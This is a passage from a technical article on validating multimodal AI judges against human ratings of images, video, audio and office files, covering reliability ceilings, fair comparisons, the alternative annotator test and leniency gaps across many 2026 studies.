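In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) studied images made from figurative prompts such as "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", for which a generator may wrongly draw a dragon. Twelve people answered four multiple-choice questions about each of 30 images. The intraclass correlation was 0.784 for one rater and 0.978 for the average of all twelve. The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average from that of a single rater, also gives 0.978: 12 × 0.784 / (1 + 11 × 0.784) = 9.408 / 9.624.

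Reliability also limits how well any judge can do. Imagine a perfect judge that always returns the common part of the score. Its correlation with the panel mean is still below 1, because the panel mean contains leftover personal deviations that no judge could predict. The correlation works out as √R. For any other judge,

correlation with the panel mean = correlation with the common part × √R,

so √R is the highest correlation that a judge can expect. (A judge can exceed it by luck in a small sample, or if its developers tuned it on the same raters' scores.) This limit is the human ceiling for a comparison with a panel mean, and it depends on both r and the number of raters:

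| Reliability of one rating | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 12 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A correlation of 0.75 with a three-person panel is therefore the best possible if r is 0.30, but mediocre if r is 0.784. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the judge, GPT-5.5, had a Spearman correlation of 0.939 with the panel mean. The ceiling was about 0.99, so noise in the human ratings explains very little of the gap between the judge's result and a perfect correlation. However, the 30 images ranged from poor to excellent, and the same twelve people's ratings would have correlated less with each other if all the images had been good.

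The first column of the table implies that a judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other, because its scores contain less noise. When r is 0.784, two people's scores correlate at about 0.78, but a perfect judge's scores correlate with one person's at 0.89.

### A common unfair comparison

Many papers report how well the judge correlates with the panel mean alongside how well one person correlates with another. This comparison favors the judge because the panel mean is a much less noisy target than one person's ratings.

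Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, compare a judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. The judge, GPT-5.1, read summaries of videos and decided which sentences of a human-written summary each one covered. It was not given the videos, so the result concerns text, but the same calculation works for images. Three undergraduates scored 240 items as a check. The correlations between pairs of students were 0.72, 0.78 and 0.78, and the judge's correlation with the students' mean was 0.71. Xu, Wu and Chang conclude that the judge is comparable to the lower end of agreement among people.

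The published figures allow a fairer comparison if the three students' scores were about equally spread out. The average correlation between two students is 0.756. A correlation with the mean of k students' scores is √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.756)) times the average correlation with each student's scores. This factor is 1.09 for three students and 1.07 for two.

| Comparison | A student | The judge |
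|---|---|---|
| As published: student with one student, judge with the mean of three | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both with one student | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Both with the mean of two students | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Before rounding, the judge trails a typical student by 0.10 or 0.11 in the two fair comparisons, and by only 0.04 in the published one. The ceiling for a three-person panel with this reliability is 0.95, so the judge could have done much better. It is clearly worse than an undergraduate, but it may still be good enough for comparing thousands of summaries, which is what Xu and colleagues used it for.

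### Leaving one rater out

The last row of that table is a leave-one-out comparison. Researchers set one rater aside, combine the other raters' scores, and measure how well the judge and the rater they set aside each agree with the same combined scores. They repeat this for each rater and average the results.

*AVENUE* (Kim, Jang and Yoo, 2026), a benchmark for editing videos with sound, compared each human rater with the majority of the others. Thirteen raters ranked the edited videos for 60 editing tasks, which gave 260 pairs to compare. A rater chose the same video as the majority of the other twelve 79.2% of the time. The main judge, Qwen3-Omni, agreed with the majority 72.5% of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Pro 73.6%. When compared with one rater at a time, people agreed 71.1% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 67.0%. The gap between people and Qwen3-Omni was therefore 4.1 points against individual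 raters and 6.7 points against the majority, which is a less noisy target. These figures may favour the judges, because Kim and colleagues left out pairs on which a judge gave a tie or changed its answer when the order of the videos was reversed.

### The alternative annotator test

A leave-one-out comparison shows how far behind a judge is, but not whether it is good enough to use. Calderon and colleagues turned the idea into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows for numerical scores:

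1. Set aside one rater.
2. For each item, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining raters' scores, using the root of the mean squared difference. Do the same for the absent rater.
3. Count the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the absent rater, and the share on which the absent rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
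5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of raters whom the judge beats. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose three people score a slide 3, 4 and 4 for relevance, and the judge is compared with each person by how close their scores are to those of the other two. If the judge gives the slide a 4, its score is closer than the first person's and as close as each of the others'. If it gives a 5, its score is as close as the first person's and further away than each of the others'.

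The allowance, ε, makes the test easier to pass than its name suggests. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. Suppose an expert is at least as close as the judge to the other experts' ratings on 75% of items, and the judge is at least as close as the expert on 65%. With enough items, the judge counts as beating the expert, because it trails by 10 points and the allowance is 20. A judge that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute given what human raters cost, but it may be less accurate than they are.

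They tried six models from 2024, all now superseded. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The skin-lesion dataset, which had six raters, is the most relevant here. Gemini-1.5-Pro beat all six raters and GPT-4o beat none, although their correlations with the human scores were close, at 0.73 and 0.67. All the models tested on the images passed for features involving colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion had an irregular border, and a single result for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference.

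A judge can also pass the test, and so qualify to replace one rater, but still give a misleading average. Suppose people's scores vary randomly around the common score with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge always scores 0.4 points too high. With a large panel, the judge is closer to the panel mean than a given person on about 69% of images, so it passes easily. Over thousands of images, however, the people's errors average out, while the judge's average stays 0.4 points too high.

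Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, used the test in a study of whether a two-hour workshop improved the way French middle-school pupils used a chatbot for science problems. GPT-4o scored the pupils' written answers from 0 to 2. People first scored a random tenth of the answers for comparison. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.740 among the people alone and 0.752 with GPT-4o included, and GPT-4o's winning rate was 1.00. GPT-4o then scored all the answers, and the 76 pupils who had attended the workshop averaged 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3 for the 40 who had not. Uniform leniency would have raised both averages equally, so the test's inability to detect it matters little here. The test also does not check for leniency toward a style of answer that the workshop encouraged, which would bias the comparison.

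In larger projects, different people often rate different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to this case. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the mixed panels is statistically no worse than within the all-human ones. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and the task mattered most. (Correcting a judge's scores, as opposed to deciding whether to use it, has its own sample-size requirements.)

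### Choosing the raters

For factual criteria, the best raters are those who can spot the fault. A dermatologist can judge a lesion better than a crowd worker, and a careful proofreader may judge a slide better than five casual viewers. For matters of taste, the raters should resemble the people who will see the images. The 22 raters in *ImagenWorld* were mostly graduate students, so their ratings can be used to estimate graduate students' taste, which may differ from that of a company's customers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers document which population their raters represent.

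Authors often rate the items themselves. They know the rubric well but hope for a particular result, so they should at least score each item without knowing which system produced it or what score the AI judge gave it.

Adding raters raises the ceiling on correlation, with diminishing returns, as the table above shows. It also reduces the error in the panel's average score. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, had two people check 155 classifications made by a language model, rating each from 1 to 5. Their averages were 4.45 and 4.81. That 0.36-point difference is nearly as large as the gap in the invented example, where the panel averages 3.5 and the judge 3.9. If raters' personal averages typically vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, a three-person panel has a standard error of about 0.14 from differences in strictness alone, and adding more images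 doesn't reduce it. A judge that scores 0.2 points above such a panel might be lenient, or the panel might happen to be strict.

Agreement also depends on whether people and the judge get the same instructions and material. Ma and colleagues gave both the same four questions and scoring. In *Video-Bench*, both had the same scale and guidelines, and each video received four human scores from a pool of ten raters. But when the judge scored visual quality, it saw a batch of videos made from the same prompt and could compare them, whereas the raters saw the videos in shuffled order. If the instructions or material differ, part of the gap between their scores comes from the set-up, and a better judge would not remove that part.

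### When the people are wrong

*Video-Bench* describes two cases in which its human raters seem to have missed an error that its judge, GPT-4o, caught. For the prompt "Skis", a generator produced a video of a snowboard. People gave the video 3 out of 3 for showing the right object, and the judge gave it 2. For "A person is air drumming", the video showed someone playing a real drum kit. People again gave 3, and the judge gave 2.

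In the usual calculation, both cases count as severity on the judge's part. If T is the correct score, the difference between judge and panel is

J − P = (J − T) − (P − T),

or the judge's error minus the panel's. If the snowboard deserves a 2, the judge made no error and the whole difference of −1 comes from the people. The benchmark's own rubric, however, reserves a 1 for objects that "fail to match the specified objects in the prompt". On that reading the people were two points too generous and the judge was one point too generous. The judge would look severe compared with the panel and lenient compared with the truth.

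The word "bias" is therefore ambiguous unless we say what it is measured against. For beauty, the only standard is the average opinion of the relevant population, so a judge that consistently departs from it is biased in the ordinary sense. For a factual criterion, a signed gap shows only that the judge and the panel differ. A gap of zero doesn't prove that either is right, since both may have missed the same flaw. The Spearman–Brown formula can't reveal shared errors either. If every rater mistakes snowboards for skis, the formula treats the mistake as part of the common score, and adding raters makes the panel's average more reliable without correcting the mistake.

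The two cases don't show that the judge is generally more accurate than people. The paper picked them as illustrations and doesn't count how often the judge or the raters were right. On average, the judge scored higher than the raters on eight of the nine criteria, so the main difference between them can't be that the judge catches overgenerous ratings. *Video-Bench* also argues that the judge reduces human bias, partly because including it improved agreement on whether a video matched its prompt overall. Alpha was 0.50 between people and the judge, compared with 0.47 among people. But a judge with less random noise would produce the same result without correcting any bias.

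A better check would be for an expert to review a sample of the disagreements without knowing which score came from the judge. The sample should also include some items on which people and the judge agree, because otherwise the expert would never see the mistakes they share.

### How often researchers check a judge

In a survey by Yang and colleagues, 37.4% of the text-generation papers that used a model as a judge explicitly compared it with human ratings. The survey used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept 3,334 on text generation. Of these, 679 used a judge and 254 compared it with human ratings. The share of judges validated against people is often given as fewer than 8%, but that figure is 254 as a share of all 3,334 papers (7.6%), including those that used no judge. In 2025 alone, 46%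 of the text-generation papers used a judge and 16% validated one, so roughly a third of those with a judge validated it.

A third is still low, and there is no clear upward trend. In a separate review of papers on long generated texts, Mei and colleagues found that the share using both people and a judge on the same criteria at one major conference rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Cost only partly explains the low share. Yang and colleagues found 179 papers that used both human raters and a judge but reported no comparison between them. In 76% of these, people and the judge had scored at least one criterion in common, so about 137 papers could probably have made the comparison without collecting more ratings.

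## How closely multimodal judges follow human ratings of images, video and documents

Published correlations between multimodal judges' scores and human ratings range from −0.26 for slides, spreadsheets and other office files to 0.99 for pictures of app screens. Much of that range comes from how researchers set up the comparison, and some comes from weaknesses in the judges. These causes are easiest to separate in studies that tested one judge on several kinds of content, or several judges on the same content.

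### Images made from marked-up instructions

Oshima and colleagues give image generators up to seven reference pictures, plus up to six images that show how to arrange them. Coloured boxes mark where each subject should go, arrows give the direction of wind or light, and small pyramids show which way a subject should face. To check their judges, they drew 168 of the generated images at random and compared the judges' scores with human ratings on six criteria. These are the Pearson correlations:

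| Criterion | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the text instruction | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Likeness to the references | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Following the visual instructions | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| No leftover boxes or arrows | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Scene coherence | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Visual quality | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
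| Average of the six | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

With 168 images, GPT-5's correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.83, so it is indistinguishable from the 0.80 between people. GPT-5 does about as well as a typical rater, but a better judge could exceed 0.80. When raters correlate at 0.80 with one another, the highest correlation a judge can reach is 0.89 with one person's ratings and higher with a panel's average. GPT-5's correlation with the score that people have in common is therefore between 0.78 (if the human ratings are averages over many people) and 0.87 (if each is one person's).

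A judge also gets some of its correlation just by telling the benchmark's four proprietary generators, which average 7.3 out of 10, from its four open-weight ones, which average 4.5. Someone using a judge to choose between two images from the same good generator should expect weaker agreement with human raters.

Agreement is higher where a rule settles the score. The judges are told to give a 4 if one complete box or arrow remains in the picture and a 1 if two or more remain, and the three judges do almost equally well on that criterion. Visual quality has no such rule, and neither judges nor people exceed a correlation of 0.57. This may be partly because quality varied little, since seven of the eight generators average more than 7 out of 10. Scene coherence varied more, with generator averages from 4.3 to 8.0, yet people's ratings still correlate at only 0.58, which suggests that people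 have different ideas of what makes a scene coherent.

The judges differ most on the visual instructions, where GPT-5 matches people and Gemini falls well short. Oshima and colleagues also tried a purely geometric test, in which an object detector finds each subject and a program checks whether the subject's centre lies inside the assigned box. This test's results correlated with human ratings at 0.51, barely below Gemini's 0.53, even though the test ignores wind, light and pose. The benchmark's published scores average GPT-5's and Gemini's, so Gemini's rating counts for half of every score for following visual instructions.

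The judges' scores may also reflect preferences that people don't fully share. All three judges' quality scores correlated more strongly with the LAION Aesthetic Predictor (version 2), a program that estimates how attractive an image is, than people's scores did (0.55 to 0.68, compared with 0.50). Noise in the human ratings could produce this difference by itself, or the judges and the predictor could both be giving high scores to features that people like less.

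### Generated app screens

In *GUI-GenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an image generator receives a software screen and an action, such as a tap on an icon, and has to draw the screen that should follow. Four experts rated 100 samples from each of five generators on a scale from 0 to 5, using the same criteria as the judges. The correlation between the experts' averages and the judges' scores was 0.99 for Nano Banana Pro, 0.98 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.96 for each of the other three generators, with a mean of 0.97.

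Those figures would require unusually close agreement among the raters. For the human ceiling to be as high as 0.9926, the unrounded figure for Nano Banana Pro, the panel's reliability would have to be 0.985. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel of four reaches that only if any two of its members correlate at about 0.94, and the raters of the marked-up images managed 0.80 at best. It seems more likely that the correlation is between averages of many ratings than that these experts agreed so closely on single screens. The samples fall into ten groups (five kinds of task in two languages), and Nano Banana Pro's average score varies among them from 46 to 84 out of 100, a range wide enough that group averages could correlate highly. The 0.97 is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a judge can grade one particular screen.

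Li and colleagues warn that correlation measures association, not absolute agreement. In their results, for example, Gemini 3 Pro gave Nano Banana Pro's five-step tasks an average of 69 out of 100, while GPT-4o gave 88 and Qwen3-VL-235B gave 92 (3.5, 4.4 and 4.6 on the original scale). Even if all three judges correlated almost perfectly with the experts, their averages couldn't all be close to the experts' average.

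### Office files

The tasks in *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) come from real requests, such as drafting a weekly report or reconciling two spreadsheets, made to the office assistant at an AI start-up with more than 100 employees. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the finished files from 0 to 1. It was given extracted text when the output was mainly text, and screenshots or page images for web pages, slides, PDFs, spreadsheets and images. People then scored 48 of the results, 24 that the judge had graded from text and 24 that it had graded from screenshots or page images.

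| | Text files | Visual files |
|---|---|---|
| People's average | 0.476 | 0.666 |
| Judge's average | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| Signed gap | +0.028 | −0.174 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.134 | 0.303 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.79 | −0.26 |

The judge does well on text. On visual files, it gives lower scores than people do, by the equivalent of 0.7 points on a 1-to-5 scale, and its ranking isn't usefully related to theirs. Raising all its scores by the same amount wouldn't help much. The gap and the mean absolute error together imply that about a fifth of the total error comes from files that the judge scored higher than people did, and those errors would get worse.

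Each column has only 24 cases, though. The 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the text correlation and −0.6 to 0.2 for the visual one. The audit still shows that the judge follows people much less closely on visual files than on text. Disagreement among the raters may explain some of that gap, since it would pull the correlation toward zero. The audit doesn't show that the judge ranks visual files backwards, because a true correlation of zero or slightly above could easily produce −0.26 in a sample this small.

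Zhong and colleagues also report inflated scores for spreadsheets and presentations, which seems to contradict the audit. However, they compared the judge's scores for visual files with its scores for text files, not with human ratings. Higher scores for one kind of file are inflated only if the files don't deserve them. In the audit, people rated the visual files much higher than the text files, while the judge gave both about the same average score. The audit is small, but it is better evidence of how well the judge agrees with people.

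Two AI judges can agree closely about visual files even when one of them shows no sign of agreeing with people, so a second judge would not have revealed the problem. When GPT-5.4 rescored the visual files from all 32 systems in the benchmark, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with Sonnet's over 1,428 cases, not far below the 0.92 for text. The systems varied a lot in strength, which makes high correlations easier to reach than in a sample of 24.

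We can only guess why visual files are so much harder to grade. One of the spreadsheet tasks came with two versions of a company's accounts, one of them full of error codes, and a good answer required finding and correcting the bad values. To check this, a grader has to compare numbers across files, which is difficult to do from page images. A grader who gives up and goes by appearance might well score more generously.

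### Answers that combine text, pictures, sound and video

One of the 893 requests in *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) comes from a user learning to crochet, who wants a clip of different patterns, some still images and the pronunciation of the word "crochet". To test their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, Patel and colleagues gave three chatbots tools for making pictures, sound and video, and collected 1,499 outputs. The judge checked each output against a list of criteria, typically about six, and an output counted as correct only if it met all of them. People marked each output correct or incorrect without seeing the checklist.

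| Output | Agreement | Scott's pi | Outputs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 74.4% | 0.31 | 281 |
| Audio | 73.6% | 0.45 | 284 |
| Text | 70.9% | 0.34 | 519 |
| Image | 66.5% | 0.28 | 415 |
| All | 70.8% | 0.41 | 1,499 |

Scott's pi is a version of Cohen's kappa that estimates chance agreement from the judge's and the people's pooled labels. Video has the highest raw agreement but a lower pi than audio, because one video verdict was much more common than the other. The published raw agreement and pi for video imply that the more common verdict made up about three-quarters of the pooled labels, which puts chance agreement at 63%.

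The overall pi of 0.41 also somewhat overstates how well the judge agrees with people. It is higher than the figure for three of the four kinds of output, and the average of all four, weighted by the number of outputs, is 0.34. This can happen when some kinds of output are correct more often than others. The judge and the people both pick up on that difference, which raises the pooled figure. The separate figures are more relevant to a user who wants to grade only images or only video.

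Whether 70.8% agreement is low depends on how often two people would agree about the same outputs, which may not be very often for open-ended requests like the crochet lesson. The strict rule for combining the criteria explains little of the disagreement, since relaxing it raised agreement to 73.2% at most. Patel and colleagues read samples of the disagreements and found that when the judge rejected an output that people accepted, the cause was usually the checklist, because a request can have several good answers and the criteria described only some of them. They also found a few plain errors, such as counting a title as a paragraph.

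The opposite disagreements, where the judge accepted an output that people rejected, are more worrying. In most of them, the user had asked for a change to a photo or video and the result no longer matched the original. The judge had been given the original, so it either failed to detect the difference or didn't treat it as a fault. Self-preference may also have made the judge lenient, because the judge and the tools that made the pictures, speech and clips were all Google models.

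### Video

Gemini-3.1-Pro's 73.6% agreement on AVENUE's pairs of edited videos is a better result than the 74.4% agreement on right-or-wrong verdicts about video, because less of it would be expected by chance. Chance agreement is 50% for choices between two videos and 63% for the right-or-wrong verdicts, so AVENUE's judge covered 47% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, while the other judge covered 31%. The agreement of AVENUE's judge was also within six points of a typical human rater's. Video judges therefore come fairly close to people when they only have to choose the better of two clips, at least on pairs where they give a consistent answer.

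Advertisements are harder to judge because the criteria range from matters of fact to guesses about an audience. *Co-Director* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and films short commercials for fictional products. Gemini 3 Pro receives the frames and soundtrack and gives four scores from 0 to 100. One score covers whether the product and logo look as they should, which a careful viewer can check, and another covers marketing appeal, which can only really be tested by seeing how viewers respond.

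*Co-Director* also uses a model's scores to make the commercials. The system produces several versions and selects the one with the highest score for quality and consistency. A version can score highest because it is good or because the judge made an error in its favour. If true quality and the judge's errors vary by the same amount, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 between scores and true quality, then on average half of the selected version's lead over the others is real and half is error. If the judge that grades the finished commercials makes similar errors, it will overrate them, even if it is neither lenient nor severe on a random sample of videos. A human check on ordinary outputs wouldn't reveal this, so the raters need to see the videos that the system selected.

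### Illustrated stories with speech

Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *What Comes Next?*, asked 32 systems to continue children's picture books. Given one page, each system produced the next illustration, the narration and a line of speech for one character. Three models judged each medium, and another three judged the page as a whole. Twenty-four people rated the systems' versions of ten pages on the same 1-to-10 scale as the models, giving 687 evaluations, or about five per system for each row of this table. The correlations are between each system's average score from the models and its average score from people.

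| Content | Human evaluations | Spearman correlation, judges and people | Krippendorff's alpha among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narration | 187 | 0.86 | 0.46–0.72 |
| Illustration | 168 | 0.88 | 0.72–0.84 |
| Speech | 151 | 0.72 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Whole page | 181 | 0.88 | 0.48–0.64 |

(The alphas are ranges because people rated four criteria for each.)

Speech is the weakest area for both human raters and AI judges. People gave a 7 or an 8 in 73% of their speech scores, so there was little variation on which to measure agreement. The judges differed widely in their average scores for the systems' speech: Audio Flamingo Next gave 8.3, MOSS-Audio 5.9 and Kimi-Audio 4.7. The benchmark uses the mean of the three, 6.3, but replacing one of the models would change it considerably. Hyeon and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into small differences in speech scores.

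In the same study, the judges' average scores were nearly the same as people's for one group of systems and higher for another. For the 12 systems built around large commercial or open-weight models, the average over all four rows was 7.84 from people and 7.83 from the judges. For the ten systems in which one model produces two of the media and a specialist tool adds the third, it was 5.14 from people and 5.76 from the judges. The comparison is rough because people saw only ten pages, while the judges' averages cover 900.

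### Why the results differ so much

The biggest difference between these studies is whether they correlate single items or averages. Hyeon and colleagues compared their judges with one another in both ways, so the effect is visible in one set of scores:

| Content | Two judges, single outputs | Two judges, averages per system |
|---|---|---|
| Narration | 0.87–0.89 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Illustration | 0.80–0.86 | 0.97–0.98 |
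| Whole page | 0.58–0.71 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Speech | 0.11–0.35 | 0.40–0.73 |

Two judges whose scores for whole pages correlate at 0.58 can thus agree almost perfectly about which systems are best. So the 0.88 between judges and people for whole pages may well be a worse result than GPT-5's 0.78 on single images.

Variety in the sample accounts for another part of the spread in agreement. Agreement is lowest for images in the study by Patel and colleagues, but among the highest for images in the picture-book study. The chatbots in the first study all used the same image generator, so the judge couldn't gain much by telling good generators from bad ones. The picture-book systems used many generators, and their image scores varied about four times as much as their speech scores. Human raters also agreed with each other most about the illustrations. Both results can be correct, but they don't show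 how well judges grade images in general.

Instructions also matter, though it is harder to tell how much. The experts who rated app screens had the judges' criteria, and agreement was very high. The people who rated the mixed answers had no checklist, and many of the disagreements concerned items on it. Giving both sides the same checklist would presumably remove some of those disagreements, but probably not the cases where the judge accepted an unfaithful edit.

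Other differences remain despite all of this. GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same 168 images and were compared with the same human ratings, but only GPT-5 followed people on the visual instructions. The contrast between text and visual office files comes from one judge in one study, although the files were different and the sample was small. Judges seem least reliable when they have to compare what they see with something else, such as a layout, a source file or an original photograph, as they did in both these cases and in the unfaithful edits. But GPT-5's agreement with people on the visual instructions was 0.76, compared with 0.75 among people, so the weakness belongs to particular models rather than to all model judges.

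## Leniency: when judges score higher than people and when lower

AI judges have a reputation for being generous. The complaint bundles together three claims, which need separate evidence:

1. The judge's scores cluster near the top of the scale.
2. People give the same items lower scores.
3. This happens across different criteria and different judges.

High scores prove nothing by themselves, because the items may be good. *ImagenWorld* contains a clear example. Its judge gave an average of 4.68 out of 5 to the images that OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 made from text prompts, which looks like grade inflation until one sees that people gave the same images 4.64. (The published averages, 0.92 and 0.91, are on a scale from 0 to 1.)

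A judge can also be lenient without giving high scores, for example if it gives an average of 2.4 to a set of bad images that people give 1.8. One judge scoring higher than people in one comparison doesn't show that judges in general are lenient.

### The "High-Score" bias of 2024

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They collected 4,414 pairs of images and instructions, such as a photograph to caption, a chart to read or a maths problem to solve, and used six AI models to generate about 17,000 answers. For the scoring test, multimodal judges graded 5,883 of these answers from 1 to 5. Six of the paper's authors provided the human ratings independently, with instructions to ignore answer length.

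The correlation with the human ratings was 0.49 for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 0.30 for Google's Gemini. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Gemini's tendency to score around 4 and seldom give a 1 or a 2, which they call a "High-Score" bias. Two open models, LLaVA and CogVLM, showed the same bias. GPT-4V's scores were more evenly distributed and closer to people's.

This is good evidence that some judges' scores clustered near the top. It is weaker evidence of leniency, because the paper compares the score distributions in a plot and measures agreement by correlation. Raising every score by the same amount would not lower the correlation, so Gemini's low correlation must have had another cause, such as failing to distinguish good answers from bad ones, or randomness.

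Repeated judgments give direct evidence of randomness. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V and Gemini repeat their judgments six times. At least four of the six scores matched in 61% of cases for GPT-4V, but only 5% for Gemini.

The researchers also showed people the judges' scores and asked whether they agreed. People accepted 70% of GPT-4V's scores and 68% of Gemini's. They would probably have rejected more of Gemini's 4s if those scores had been far too high. But someone who sees a 4 first may accept it for an answer they would have given a 3, so this result doesn't rule out leniency in Gemini. All of these judges are now obsolete, and later studies have directly measured the gap between judges' scores and people's.

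### Opposite gaps in *ImagenWorld*

Sani and colleagues reported the signed difference between the scores of their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those of the human raters on each of the four criteria. The correlations below come from a leave-one-out comparison with the average of two raters.

| Criterion | Signed gap, 0-to-1 scale | Signed gap, 1-to-5 scale | Correlation, one person | Correlation, judge |
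|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | −0.07 | −0.28 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Aesthetic quality | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Content coherence | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Artifacts | +0.06 | +0.24 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Overall | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The judge scored more than a quarter of a point lower than people on prompt relevance and nearly a quarter of a point higher on artifacts. These errors mostly cancelled out, so the overall gap alone makes the judge look about as strict as people. A team that used this judge to report on its images would understate how well they follow instructions and overstate how free of flaws they are.

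An unusually strict panel can't explain the contrast. If the raters had simply been strict, the judge would look lenient on all four criteria.

Artifacts are also the only criterion on which the judge agreed with people less than another person did. Sani and colleagues conclude that the judge penalises flaws such as unreadable text, glitches at edges and misaligned layouts too lightly. Its leniency on this criterion therefore seems to come at least partly from missing or underweighting faults, not just from using the scale more generously.

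The gap also depends on whether the task is to create a new image or edit an existing one. The benchmark has three tasks of each kind, and the paper lists the judge's average score and people's average score for each generator on each task, 36 pairs in all. In the 20 pairs for new images, the average gap is close to zero. In the 16 pairs for edits, the judge scores lower than people in 15 and the same in one, and it averages 0.17 points lower on the 1-to-5 scale. The largest gap is for Gemini 2.0 Flash's edits based on several reference images, which the judge scores 0.44 points lower than people do, even though it comes from the same company.

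The judge may score both edits and prompt relevance lower than people do because it deducts more when a generator doesn't follow instructions. Generators often ignore an editing instruction or redraw the whole picture, and people's average score for prompt relevance was only 0.46 on the editing tasks, compared with 0.72 for images made from text alone. But this can't be a general rule, even for Google's models. When Gemini 3 Flash graded chatbots' mixed-media answers in the study by Patel and colleagues, the outputs it accepted but people rejected were mostly unfaithful edits.

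Unequal gaps between the judge's scores and people's also changed the ranking of the generators. On images made from text prompts, the judge underrated UNO by 0.24 points and overrated Infinity by 0.12. People ranked UNO fifth of ten, but the judge ranked it eighth, just behind Infinity.

For the strongest generator, GPT-Image-1, the judge's average score was close to the human average, but the judge ranked the images poorly. On images made from text prompts, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was 0.39, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the other nine generators. GPT-Image-1 also had the lowest or joint lowest correlation on each of the other five tasks.

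The narrow range of people's scores probably explains much of this. Their overall scores for GPT-Image-1 on that task had a standard deviation of only 0.10, the smallest of the ten, and the raters also agreed less with each other about its images than about any other model's.

### A judge that was lenient toward one system and severe toward another

In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) tested three AI models on 280 questions about text, audio, video and images. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and three people scored the answers from 0 to 5 using the same rubric, which covers both the answer and its justification. The judge also received the correct answer to each question.

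According to Shih and colleagues, the judge typically scored 0.1 to 0.3 points below the average of the three people, because it penalised poor justifications more heavily. Their own table of averages doesn't support this as a general statement. Here are the results with the four kinds of question weighted equally:

| System that answered | People's average | Judge's average | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
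| Gemini 2.5 | 3.93 | 4.20 | +0.27 |
| Phi-4 | 2.76 | 2.66 | −0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.68 | 2.48 | −0.20 |
| All three | 3.12 | 3.11 | −0.01 |

The judge scored Gemini 2.5 above the human average on all four kinds of question, by as much as 0.54 points on video, and scored Qwen 2.5 below it on all four. "0.1 to 0.3 points below" fairly describes the results for Qwen and some of those for Phi-4, but the judge was neither severe nor lenient over the whole table.

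A study with only one human rater could find the judge either lenient or severe, depending on the rater. Across all systems and kinds of question, the strictest of the three raters averaged 2.88 and the most generous averaged 3.29. The judge averaged 3.11, which is 0.23 points above the strictest rater and 0.18 points below the most generous.

The judge may have favoured Gemini 2.5 because Google made both models, or it may have exaggerated a real difference in quality. The study can't separate these explanations because the only strong system came from the judge's own company. In the picture-book study by Hyeon and colleagues, by contrast, the judges matched people's average score on the stronger group of systems and overrated the weaker group. Judges are therefore not consistently more lenient towards either good or bad work.

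### Studies with mostly positive gaps

GPT-5 gave higher scores than human raters did in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a July 2026 study by Morabito, McDonald and colleagues. The researchers asked 162 people to complete three tasks with a chatbot: recreating a picture, writing to an employer about a job, and making up funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged its scores over three runs. As a check, three people rated 54 submissions for each task on the same rubrics, without knowing GPT-5's scores or which chatbot had helped.

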